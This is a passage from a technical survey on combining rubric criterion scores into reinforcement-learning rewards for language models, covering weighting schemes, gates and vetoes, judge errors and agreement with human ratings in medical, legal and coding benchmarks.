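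When criteria conflict, changing their weights can change which answer gets the higher reward. In the running example, answer A is more correct and answer B is clearer, and A gets the higher reward only if correctness has more than 62.5% of the weight. Suppose a developer sets weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for clarity in a single category. At POW3R's limits, these become 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47 and 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, so correctness has 51% of the total weight and B gets the higher reward. MetaRubric's ordering rule would keep the weight of a must-have correctness criterion above that of a should-have clarity criterion, but it would still allow correctness to have 55% of the weight, and B would get the higher reward. Focal Reward could shift the weights much further. If the weighted average scores were 9 for correctness and 6 for clarity, correctness would keep only about 13% of the weight.

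| Method | What changes a criterion's influence | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | Spread of its scores within the group | No explicit limit; the stated weights multiply the normalised scores |
| Whitening | Correlation with other rewards | No limit that keeps weights positive |
| MetaRubric | Failures, relative to other groups of criteria | Order of severity, maximum size, average adjustment of zero |
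| Focal Reward | Distance from a full score | Total weight stays the same |
| POW3R | Spread of verdicts within its category | Factor between 0.67 and 1.5, equal shares for categories |
| Rubric Response Theory | Estimated difficulty and discrimination | The rubric's weights play no part; meeting one more criterion always raises the reward |

Shen and colleagues mix the rubric's weights with weights calculated from the rollouts. The calculated weight is larger for criteria that distinguish between rollouts and smaller for those that correlate with other criteria. The mixture averaged 63.0 on their four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for the rubric's weights alone.

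The methods also differ in whether the weights return to their original values. In Focal Reward, they do so as soon as all criteria are equally close to a full score. In POW3R, the factors gradually return to 1 when the spreads in a category become equal. MetaRubric's adjustments accumulate, so a group that gained weight early keeps it even after its error falls to the average.

Developers can check whether an adjustment has served the original priorities by scoring the trained policy with the original weights. Tyagi and colleagues did this on the image questions, and POW3R still came out ahead. This check is reliable only if the original weights were well chosen. The main results for all these methods come from programs, answer keys or model judges, so they don't show whether people would prefer the new policies' answers.

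## Gates, vetoes and other alternatives to the weighted sum

In a weighted sum, a point on one criterion adds the same amount to the reward regardless of the answer's other scores, and no choice of weights changes this. If correctness and clarity each have a weight of 0.5, raising clarity from 3 to 8 out of 10 adds 2.5 to the reward whether the answer is right or wrong. Gates, vetoes and similar rules let the effect of one score depend on the others, so some failures can lower the reward by more than a weighted sum would allow.

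### When adding scores is justified

Decision theorists have long studied this assumption, and Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is a standard reference. The central condition is preferential independence. Suppose two answers have the same correctness score but differ in clarity and brevity. Clarity and brevity are preferentially independent of correctness if a reader would choose the same answer whether both are correct or both are wrong.

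*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* explains that an additive function can represent a person's ranking when preferential independence holds for every subset of the criteria. With only two criteria, a further condition is necessary. Morton's *Multiattribute value elicitation* also treats preferential independence as basic to methods that value an option by summing its scores.

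A weighted sum gives the same credit for clarity whether an answer is right or wrong, but the value of clarity to readers can depend on correctness. Most readers prefer a clear correct answer to a muddled correct one. If both answers recommend the wrong dose of a drug, however, clarity may be worthless or even harmful, because a clear mistake is easier to believe. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1 on correctness and 8 on clarity gets 4.5, which is higher than the 4 given to an answer that scores 5 on correctness and 3 on clarity.

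Such interactions may be small for most answers, since allowing for them barely improved Sprejer and colleagues' predictions of simulated ratings. But a good average fit doesn't rule out large errors on rare answers such as fluent but dangerous advice.

Preferential independence permits an additive function, Σ f_k(s_k), in which each f_k can be a curve. A weighted sum also requires every f_k to be a straight line, so that going from 9 to 10 is worth as much as going from 0 to 1. GRPO requires further assumptions because its advantages depend on how far apart the rewards are, while preferential independence concerns only their order. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications overlook the extra assumptions about strength of preference.

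### A balanced answer that no weights put first

Suppose three answers have these scores for correctness and clarity: X gets 10 and 0, Y gets 0 and 10, and Z gets 4.5 and 4.5. A person may well prefer Z, since X is unreadable and Y is wrong. If correctness has weight w and clarity 1 − w, the rewards are

X: 10w, Y: 10(1 − w), Z: 4.5

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so X or Y always gets at least 5 and beats Z. No non-negative weights can put Z first. If Z had scored 5.5 on both criteria, any correctness weight between 0.45 and 0.55 would have put it first.

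If X, Y and Z are the only rollouts in a GRPO group, training also makes Z less likely whatever the weights are. The three rewards always add up to 14.5, so their average is 4.83, and Z's reward is always below that. With equal weights, X and Y each get an advantage of +0.71 and Z gets −1.41.

A curved additive function avoids the problem. For example, adding the square roots of the scores gives 3.16 for X and Y and 4.24 for Z. Z scores higher because the first few points on each criterion count for more than the last few.

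A rule that protects individual readers has to combine the scores of each answer before averaging across answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers are like X and half are like Y. The policy averages 5 on each criterion, which is better than Z on both. One might defend the weighted sum on these grounds, but a reader who asks one question gets either an unreadable answer or a wrong one. Under the minimum rule, the mixture of X and Y averages 0, and a policy that always writes Z averages 4.5.

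### Rules that limit compensation

The table applies seven rules to X, Y and Z and to answers A and B from the running example. Here s₁ is correctness and s₂ is clarity. For the veto, suppose A is accurate except for one dangerous piece of advice.

| Rule | Reward | X (10, 0) | Y (0, 10) | Z (4.5, 4.5) | A (9, 4) | B (6, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
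| Minimum | min(s₁, s₂) | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Product, as a geometric mean | √(s₁s₂) | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.3 |
| Strict priority for correctness | 21s₁ + s₂ | 210 | 10 | 99 | 193 | 135 |
| Threshold gate | (s₁ + s₂)/2 if s₁ ≥ 4, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Veto | (s₁ + s₂)/2 if no dangerous advice, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Criteria that must all hold | 1 if s₁ ≥ 4 and s₂ ≥ 4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

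When the reward is the lowest criterion score, a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. This rule ranks Z above A because A scores only 4 for clarity, and making A's facts perfect would not raise its reward. The rule also treats a 4 for clarity as equal to a 4 for correctness. So if a judge marks every response down by the same amount on one criterion, the ranking can change, whereas it would stay the same under a weighted sum.

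The product allows some compensation, so A beats Z, but a zero on either criterion removes all credit. An extra point is worth most where the answer is weakest. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules on several properties at once, gives the gradient of the geometric mean R of N scores:

∂R/∂s_j = R / (N s_j)

For answer A, another point of clarity raises the reward by about 0.75, and another point of correctness raises it by about 0.33. Doubling every clarity score would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, but adding a point to every clarity score could change how the answers rank.

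*C-MORAL* also describes a smooth version of the minimum:

R = −(1/k) log Σ exp(−k s_j)

The constant k determines how closely the formula follows the worst score. With k = 1, A gets 3.99 and Z gets 3.81, although the true minimum ranks Z higher. With k = 2, A gets 4.00 and Z gets 4.15, which matches the true minimum's order. Unlike the geometric mean, the formula also works with negative scores, such as those GDPO produces when it normalises each criterion.

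Strict priority compares answers on correctness and uses clarity only to break ties. The formula in the table does this if scores go up in half-points, because half a point of correctness adds 10.5 and clarity can add at most 10. The formula is still a weighted sum, with about 95% of the weight on correctness, so it can't rank Z first among X, Y and Z. HelpSteer2's annotators used a similar order of priorities when they chose between two answers.

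A threshold gate blocks Y because its correctness score is below 4. Above the threshold, a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another, and X still beats Z. Raising the threshold to 5 would leave Z with no reward. A gate can also apply to only part of the reward, as in Liu and colleagues' length reward.

A veto removes credit when an answer contains a named error. Mathematically, it is a gate that requires the error to be absent. In practice, the two can differ when the judge returns no verdict, because a gate may withhold credit while a veto leaves it in place.

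A rule that requires several criteria to hold together treats Z, A and B as equally good. Rubrics can have several such groups, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds them up with weights:

r = Σ_g W_g Π_{k in g} q_k / Σ_g W_g

where q_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and W_g is the total weight of the criteria in group g. Criteria within a group can't compensate for one another, but groups can. A judge that gives a single overall rating, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, could apply any of these rules without stating which.

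### Gates and vetoes in training

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. The rubrics distinguish essential from additional criteria, as in rDPO. If a criterion concerns a value such as a time or an option letter, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program checks it. For other criteria, a judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is

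r = m_content × m_format × Σ w_k s_k

The factor m_content is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The factor m_format is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages.

Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria with weights 3 and 2, and an additional criterion with weight 1. An answer that scores 1, 0.5 and 1 on them, in that order, gets 5, which is its weighted sum. Answers that score 0.5, 0.5 and 1 or 1, 0 and 1 both get 0, although their weighted sums are 3.5 and 4.

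The raw score needed to pass the gate depends on the other rollouts in the group, because the method first rescales each criterion's scores within that group. With a threshold of 0.5, raw scores of 0.4, 0.65 and 1 become 0, 0.42 and 1, so the middle answer fails an essential criterion even though its raw score was above the threshold. Raw scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 become 0, 0.17 and 0.5, so the best of three failures counts as partly successful and can pass the gate. This gives the policy something to learn from a group in which every rollout failed, but it also rewards an inadequate answer.

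Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and compared their method with a reward for the final answer alone. The table shows averages over 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric with gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent, but they can't be attributed to the gate, because the method also added the rubrics, score stretching and checks on intermediate steps. No experiment removed only the gate. For both methods, the researchers also reported results from whichever saved version of the model scored highest on the benchmarks, which inflates all the trained models' scores.

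Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use a veto for a similar task. Gemini 3 Pro wrote rubrics for 50,248 questions about images, with about seven criteria each. Most criteria concern what the image shows, and the rest concern reasoning or instructions. A judge answers yes or no on each criterion without seeing the image. With equal shares for the final answer and the rubric, the reward is

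r = 0.5 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where the sums cover only criteria with positive weights. The rubrics also list pitfalls, such as a likely misreading of a chart. If the judge confirms that an answer falls into one, the answer loses its credit for both the final answer and the rubric.

For example, an answer with the correct final result that meets criteria worth 9 of 10 points gets 0.95. One confirmed pitfall reduces this to 0. The rubric-writing instructions give pitfalls a weight of only −1 or −2, while other criteria can have up to 5. If pitfalls were simply added to the rubric sum, one with a weight of −1 would lower the reward to 0.90. The veto therefore gives the criteria with the smallest stated weights the largest effect on the reward, regardless of the size of those weights.

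If the judge call about a pitfall keeps failing, the method records no violation and the veto does not apply. An unresolved verdict on the final answer counts as zero.

On four measures of general ability and academic knowledge, the model averaged 64.93 before reinforcement learning and 66.25 after training on final answers alone. Adding the rubric reward raised the average to 67.74. Another version, which normalised each criterion separately and applied its credit only to the text up to the sentence that supported the judge's verdict, averaged 68.04. On seven measures of visual mathematics, charts and logic, that version scored 62.45, compared with 61.94 for final answers alone. Tian and colleagues did not test the reward without the veto, and the runs with and without rubrics used different batch sizes, so the veto's separate effect is unknown.

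### Credit that depends on other criteria

Failing one criterion often undermines only some of the others. If an answer gives the wrong dose, its explanation of why that dose is right deserves little credit, but its advice about when to see a doctor may still be useful. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent such dependencies as a graph in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. Their method, GEAR, lowers the credit for a criterion when the criteria it depends on are probably not met.

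A language model builds the graph from the prompt and rubric before training. It can link two criteria in three ways, each with a factor λ for the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails:

| Link | λ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | The dependent criterion still has much value on its own |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | It has little value on its own |
| Activation | 0 | It applies only if the other criterion holds |

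An activation link can also switch off a penalty. For instance, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

The judge supplies a probability p_i that criterion i holds. GEAR works through the graph from prerequisites to dependent criteria and calculates

q_i = p_i × Π_j [q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji]

where j runs over the prerequisites of criterion i. The reward is then Σ w_i q_i divided by the sum of the positive weights. If every λ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum, which the paper calls flat aggregation. If every λ is 0 and the verdicts on prerequisites are yes or no, it is a hard gate.

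Suppose "gives the right dose" has weight 5 and "explains the dose" has weight 3, with the first a strong prerequisite for the second. The judge gives the explanation a probability of 0.9. The reward depends on its verdict about the dose as follows:

| Probability that the dose is right | Flat sum | Hard gate at 0.5 | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

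A small change in the judge's opinion nearly triples the reward under the hard gate. Under GEAR, the reward rises by about 40%.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, changing only the aggregation rule. The scores are averages over medical conversations (HealthBench), writing (WritingBench) and the analysis of legal cases (PLawBench), with three runs per condition:

| Aggregation rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
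|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate used the same graph as GEAR but did worse than ignoring the graph. Standard deviations between runs were below one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

A different judge from the one used in training produced these scores. GEAR also scored higher under HealthBench's official grading, at 61.5 compared with 55.2 for the flat sum. The official score is also a flat weighted sum, so the policies trained on that kind of score did worse on it than the policies trained with GEAR. This makes it less likely that GEAR led only because the measure favoured it.

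The score depended on which links the graph contained. On HealthBench, randomly rearranging the links lowered the Qwen model's score from 62.9 to 55.8, slightly below the flat sum's 56.7. Keeping the original links but using the same λ for all of them gave 60.4. Two people checked 180 links and judged 91.7% of them valid, but they did not look for missing links.

A developer can get much of the benefit without a graph in the reward by writing each dependency into the text of the criterion and then using the flat sum. A criterion might read "explains the dose, if the dose is correct". In the experiments, this method raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3.

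GEAR can also withhold credit that an answer deserves. When the judge scored both a criterion and its prerequisite as met, GEAR kept only 27% of the dependent criterion's credit on average, and the hard gate kept 19%. A single well-supported prerequisite would leave at least half the credit, so other criteria further up the graph probably caused much of this loss. On human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% and the hard gate 23%.

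People also compared 250 pairs of answers from the two kinds of policy without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the GEAR answer in 72.9% of pairs (95% confidence interval 66.7% to 78.3%). They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, and no experts checked the facts, so this is weaker evidence about which answers readers would want.

### Ties, lost signals and judge errors

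Strict rules give the policy fewer distinctions to learn from. Suppose a rubric has eight yes-or-no criteria and a rollout meets each one with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. Only 5.8% of rollouts meet all eight. If the reward requires all eight, 39% of 16-rollout groups contain no rollout that earns it, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. With a probability of 0.5 per criterion, that share rises to 94%. A weighted sum would still separate most of the rollouts.

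*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* observed this problem when it put all of a prompt's criteria into one group. About two-thirds of the groups of eight rollouts received identical rewards. The paper's formula for the incentive helps explain why partial progress goes unrewarded. If criteria hold independently, raising the probability of criterion i increases the expected reward at the rate

(W_g / Σ W) × Π_{j in g, j ≠ i} p_j

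If a policy meets each of eight criteria in a single group independently with probability 0.5, and the reward requires all eight, then raising the probability of meeting one criterion increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.008, compared with 0.125 under equal weights. When each probability is 0.9, the all-or-nothing rate is 0.48. The two rules give the same incentive at about 0.74, so requiring all the criteria suits a policy that already meets most of them. In the paper's medical experiments, partial credit within each of several groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Shan and Shao describe a more general trade-off, in which dense rewards speed up learning but may miss overall quality, while sparse rewards can capture it but slow learning down.

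A gate also makes a judge's mistakes more damaging. If a judge wrongly fails a flawless answer on one of eight equally weighted criteria, the answer loses an eighth of its reward under a weighted sum, but all of it under a gate that requires all eight. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of individual criteria but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, even though their rubrics had only about three criteria each. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that answers met, and its errors were independent, a gate with eight criteria would deny credit to 34% of flawless answers, while a weighted sum would reduce their reward by an average of 5%.

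Wrongly passing an answer can be just as damaging as wrongly failing one. Suppose all 16 rollouts should fail a gate, but the judge passes one. That rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, and training strongly reinforces an answer that may be no better than the other 15.

Checking the gated criteria with a program reduces this risk. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the question was which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The answer described the process at length without naming the boiler, and a judge still gave it full credit. A version of the judge that had to extract the name for a program to check found none and gave zero. Removing the program raised the rate of undeserved credit from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to fool the judge, and from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never stated a final result.

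## How closely combined scores match human judgements

A combined score is a good training reward only if people mostly prefer the answers it ranks higher. Researchers check this by asking people to judge existing answers and comparing their judgements with the combined scores. Published results range from barely better than guessing to nearly 90% agreement, partly because studies measure agreement differently and ask different people.

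### Measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the score ranks in the same order as humans do. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Pearson's correlation has the same range but measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line. Explained variance, R², compares the squared prediction errors with the variance of the human ratings. Average error is the mean distance between score and rating.

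Suppose people rate answers A to D from the running example 8, 7, 4 and 9:

| Score | A, B, C, D | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman | Pearson | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.5, 7.5, 5, 9 | 83% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correctness at 0.7 | 7.5, 6.9, 5, 9 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| The same, minus four points | 3.5, 2.9, 1, 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.98 | −3.43 | 3.90 |
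| 7 for every answer | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 50%, guessing on ties | undefined | undefined | 0 | 1.50 |

Subtracting four points from every answer's score changes neither the ranking nor GRPO's advantages, but it makes R² and the average error worse than they would be if every answer were scored 7.

Pairwise accuracy and Spearman's correlation ignore the size of the gaps between answers, which GRPO uses in groups of three or more. Pearson's correlation within a group is closer to what GRPO needs. If a_i is rollout i's advantage from the judge's rewards and h_i is the advantage it would get from human ratings, then

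average of (a_i − h_i)² = 2(1 − r)

where r is Pearson's correlation between the rewards and the ratings in that group. With equal weights in the example, the average squared difference is 0.26.

Pairwise accuracy can depend heavily on how ties are handled. *AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark of audio descriptions for university lectures, tested a rubric judge on 250 controlled pairs. The judge's total scores differed in 72% of the pairs, and it ranked 88.3% of those correctly. Guessing on the ties would give 77.6% accuracy across all pairs, and counting them as errors, as Liang and colleagues do, would give about 64%. Breaking ties with finer scores and other measures decided 99% of the pairs, with an accuracy of 85.4%.

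A high correlation can also come from comparing answers to different prompts, which GRPO never does. Suppose an easy prompt has two answers with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and human ratings of 4 and 5, and a hard prompt has two answers with rewards of 0.3 and 0.2 and human ratings of 1 and 2. Spearman's correlation over all four answers is 0.6, but the reward ranks the two answers to each prompt in the wrong order, so GRPO would reinforce the worse one.

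Comparisons between models hide even more scoring errors, because errors on individual answers cancel out when averaged over many answers. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images, rubric scores ranked five models in the same order as human votes did (a Spearman correlation of 1). The rubric scores could still often be wrong about which of two answers from the same model is better.

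### How human disagreement limits agreement

If three-quarters of readers prefer one answer in every pair, a score that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen reader only 75% of the time. Two randomly chosen readers will agree with each other in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. A judge that matches readers at that same 62.5% rate still has room to improve, because it picks the majority's choice in only 75% of pairs.

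For ratings, the limit depends on reliability, which is the share of the variance in a panel's average rating that reflects the opinion its members have in common. If one rater has reliability R₁, the average of k raters has

R_k = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

and no score can be expected to correlate with that average at more than √R_k. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculated these limits for SummEval, the 1,600 news summaries that Haldar and colleagues also used. For coherence, one expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.56 and the average of three had 0.79, which puts the limit at 0.89. A judge that correlates with the experts at 0.57 has therefore reached about two-thirds of what is possible.

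### HealthBench and its validation

HealthBench is the best-known test of a judge on individual criteria. Physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion covers a specific expectation, such as accurate facts or advice to seek urgent care when necessary. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for content an answer should avoid. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

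Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria involved, 85% were specific to one conversation and 30% described content to avoid.

HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, was validated only on the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the validation data as 60,896 physician verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians.

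The measure of agreement was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of cases in which the judge and physician both chose "met", divided by the number of times the judge chose it plus the number of times the physician did. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always chose it would agree with them in 77% of cases but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

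GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* found 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 cases. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of HealthBench's seven themes, and it never ranked in the bottom third of physicians.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest was specific to individual cases, so recalibrating the strict physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, but not when the medical question had no settled answer.

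In HealthBench's validation, GPT-4.1 applied the consensus criteria about as consistently as a physician does. The validation did not test the weights, because physicians judged individual criteria and never rated whole answers. No published study appears to have compared HealthBench's weighted totals with physicians' overall judgements of the same answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also checked its judge against physicians on individual rubric decisions, 82,500 in total.

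*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for prioritising one criterion over another. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) had five people rate how necessary each criterion was in 60 rubrics written by experts. In the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the experts' weights had an average rank correlation of only 0.195 with the panel's ratings. The correlation was negative in ten of them, meaning the experts tended to give more weight to criteria the panel rated less necessary.

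### Clinicians' scores and their own preferences

The nearest available test in medicine uses criterion scores from clinicians instead of a language model. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,168 comparisons in which a clinician chose the better of two answers and also scored both from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The chosen answer had the lower accuracy score in only 2.1% of comparisons and the lower harmlessness score in 4.0%. The two answers tied on accuracy in 37% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 42%.

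Elhassan and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to predict the clinicians' choices from weighted sums of score differences. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than a coin toss and 1 for one that predicts every choice with certainty. The last column converts this to the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the clinician's chosen answer.

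| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these, plus refusals and referrals | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to clinical safety. Their figures suggest a weaker conclusion, because clinicians rarely preferred an answer they had scored as less safe. More often, the two answers had equal safety scores and clinicians chose between them on other grounds. Completeness may also matter medically, since an incomplete answer may be missing a warning.

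The results suggest that a weighted sum with suitable weights can predict clinicians' choices fairly well. But each clinician supplied both the scores and the choice, so a general impression could have shaped both. A judge's scores would contain additional errors.

### From single criteria to the total

Averaging scores on several criteria can make the total more reliable than the individual scores. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors each completed the same 10 scenarios with human doctors and two AI systems. The researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.915 for the total rubric score and 0.712 for physical examination, but agreement was poor on more subjective qualities, such as explaining information clearly.

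Even an accurate judge may fail to rank two similar answers correctly. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, one answer meets six of them and another meets four, and the judge is right on 90% of verdicts, with independent errors. The better answer gets the higher total 83% of the time, the two tie 12% of the time, and the worse answer scores higher 4% of the time. Mistakes are rarer when the gap in the number of criteria met is larger.

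In *BankerToolBench* (2026), investment bankers compared AI-generated work without knowing which model had produced it. Rubric scores matched the bankers' preferences less well when the scores were close, and matched preferences about accuracy much better than preferences about formatting. When questioned afterwards, many bankers admitted that they had missed critical points, such as whether spreadsheet values came from formulas or had been typed in, so some of the disagreement was their error.

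### Summed criteria compared with one overall verdict

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) found that summing a judge's scores on separate criteria can match human judgements less closely than judging without criteria. The comparison used 3,785 pairs of programs from BigCodeReward, where people had chosen the better program or declared a tie. The judge was always Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which could also see evidence such as a program's output or screenshots.

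| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Summed criteria, equal weights | 47.5% |
| Summed criteria, weights from a language model | 49.6% |
| Refined criteria, summed with equal weights | 51.6% |
| Refined criteria, summed with weights from a language model | 55.0% |
| Refined criteria, programs compared on each | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

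People preferred the first program in 45.0% of pairs, so always choosing it would have matched their preference almost as often as the worst of these sums did.

In the four summing methods, the judge decided separately for each program whether it met a criterion. In the next method, the judge decided which program met each criterion better, and a language model used all the verdicts to make a final decision. Most of the improvement came from comparing the programs directly. When the judge assessed each program separately but a language model still made the final decision, the refined criteria reached only 53.3%.

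A likely reason is that yes-or-no verdicts don't record how well a program meets a criterion. Two programs can both satisfy "the output is easy to read" even if one's output is much easier to read than the other's. Equal totals also count as wrong whenever people preferred one program, and people called only 11.6% of the pairs ties.

When the judge compared two programs on each criterion, the one shown first won 44.4% of the verdicts and the one shown second won 31.5%, so CriterAlign discards verdicts that change when the order is reversed. The judge can also credit a program for a feature it lacks. In one example, it favoured a program for letting users change settings while the program ran, although neither program allowed this.

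The full method also gives the judge written guidance, based on a separate fifth of the data, about where its overall verdicts differed from people's. Adding this guidance to the single overall comparison raised agreement to 64.4%. The criteria therefore account for only about two of the full method's six points of improvement. The order was similar on WebDevJudge, a set of web development tasks. Agreement there was 61.1% for separately judged criteria, 65.0% for one overall comparison and 68.0% for CriterAlign without the guidance.

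During training, comparing rollouts in pairs takes many more judge calls than scoring them individually. Scoring 16 rollouts separately on each of eight criteria takes 128 calls. Comparing every pair on every criterion takes 960, or 1,920 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with human judges in legal work. In the study, 51 lawyers assessed answers to 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. On some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer with a rubric written by legal experts, and on others they chose the better of two answers.

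The lawyers' direct choices favoured the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their rubric totals, with ties counted as half. Direct choices also took less than half as long. For each task, Yang and colleagues combined the lawyers' judgements to rank the three quality levels. The average Spearman correlation with the intended ranking was 0.908 for direct choices and 0.150 for rubrics. This gap looks larger than the difference in accuracy because each ranking combined many judgements and had only three levels.

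Two answers of different intended quality got the same number of rubric points on an individual criterion about three-quarters of the time. All eight models tested as judges, including GPT-5.4, recovered the intended order better from direct comparisons of the answers than from rubric scores.

However, much of the advantage of direct choices may come from length, since better answers in this dataset were usually longer. The researchers reversed which answer was longer in 300 comparisons and estimated that about 66% of the direct choices' lead over chance was associated with length. Without that part, their accuracy would be about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. The correction may also remove some real quality, because thorough legal work often needs more words.

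The standard is also debatable, because an instruction to write excellent work doesn't guarantee a better result. Lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues about which quality level was better in only 66.2% of cases.

### Results in favour of rubrics

Rubrics helped in other tests. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared judges of personal health advice with six clinical experts. Replacing general principles with detailed yes-or-no criteria raised the intraclass correlation between the judge's and experts' total scores from 0.291 to 0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on individual criteria, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.431 to 0.787. These gains show that a judge can apply detailed criteria much as experts do, but the experts might have ranked the answers differently without a rubric.

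The highest agreement with people's overall choices is 89.0%, which Liang and colleagues reached on retail writing. Their weighted sum had advantages over the sums in CriterAlign because they fitted the weights to human choices, reused a fixed list of criteria and kept only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. CriterAlign's sums used criteria that a language model wrote for each task, and were tested on a dataset that included ties and may have included many pairs of nearly equal quality.

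### CogEvol's reward and human ratings

Few studies have compared an actual training reward with human ratings of whole answers. *CogEvol* (2026) did so for models that write interactive web pages for teaching, such as simulations and games. Its reward is a weighted average of several scores:

- a visual judge's score, with weight 0.4
- a content judge's score, with weight 0.3
- a program's test of whether the controls work, with weight 0.3
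- two checks on how the page looks on different screens, with weight 0.1 each

A gate sets the reward to zero if the page does not work at all. People rated the overall quality of 128 pages from 0 to 5 without seeing the rewards.

| Reward | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Visual and content judges only | 0.715 | 0.741 |
| Full reward with gate | 0.675 | 0.749 |

The difference between the two Spearman correlations is far too small to be meaningful with 128 pages. The fall in Pearson's correlation is easier to explain, because the gate gave zero to 18 pages that looked complete but did not respond to the user, while people gave 13 of them at least partial credit for what was on the screen.

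That credit was small, averaging 0.32 out of 5 across the 18 pages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 over all the pages and the human ratings averaged 0.25. If the 0.54 includes the zeros, the averages for the other 110 pages were about 0.63 and 0.28. The broken pages therefore scored well below the rest on both measures, but the gap was nearly three times as large in the reward. *CogEvol* defends the zero as a deliberate departure from human scoring, meant to stop the policy from earning reward for pages that don't work.

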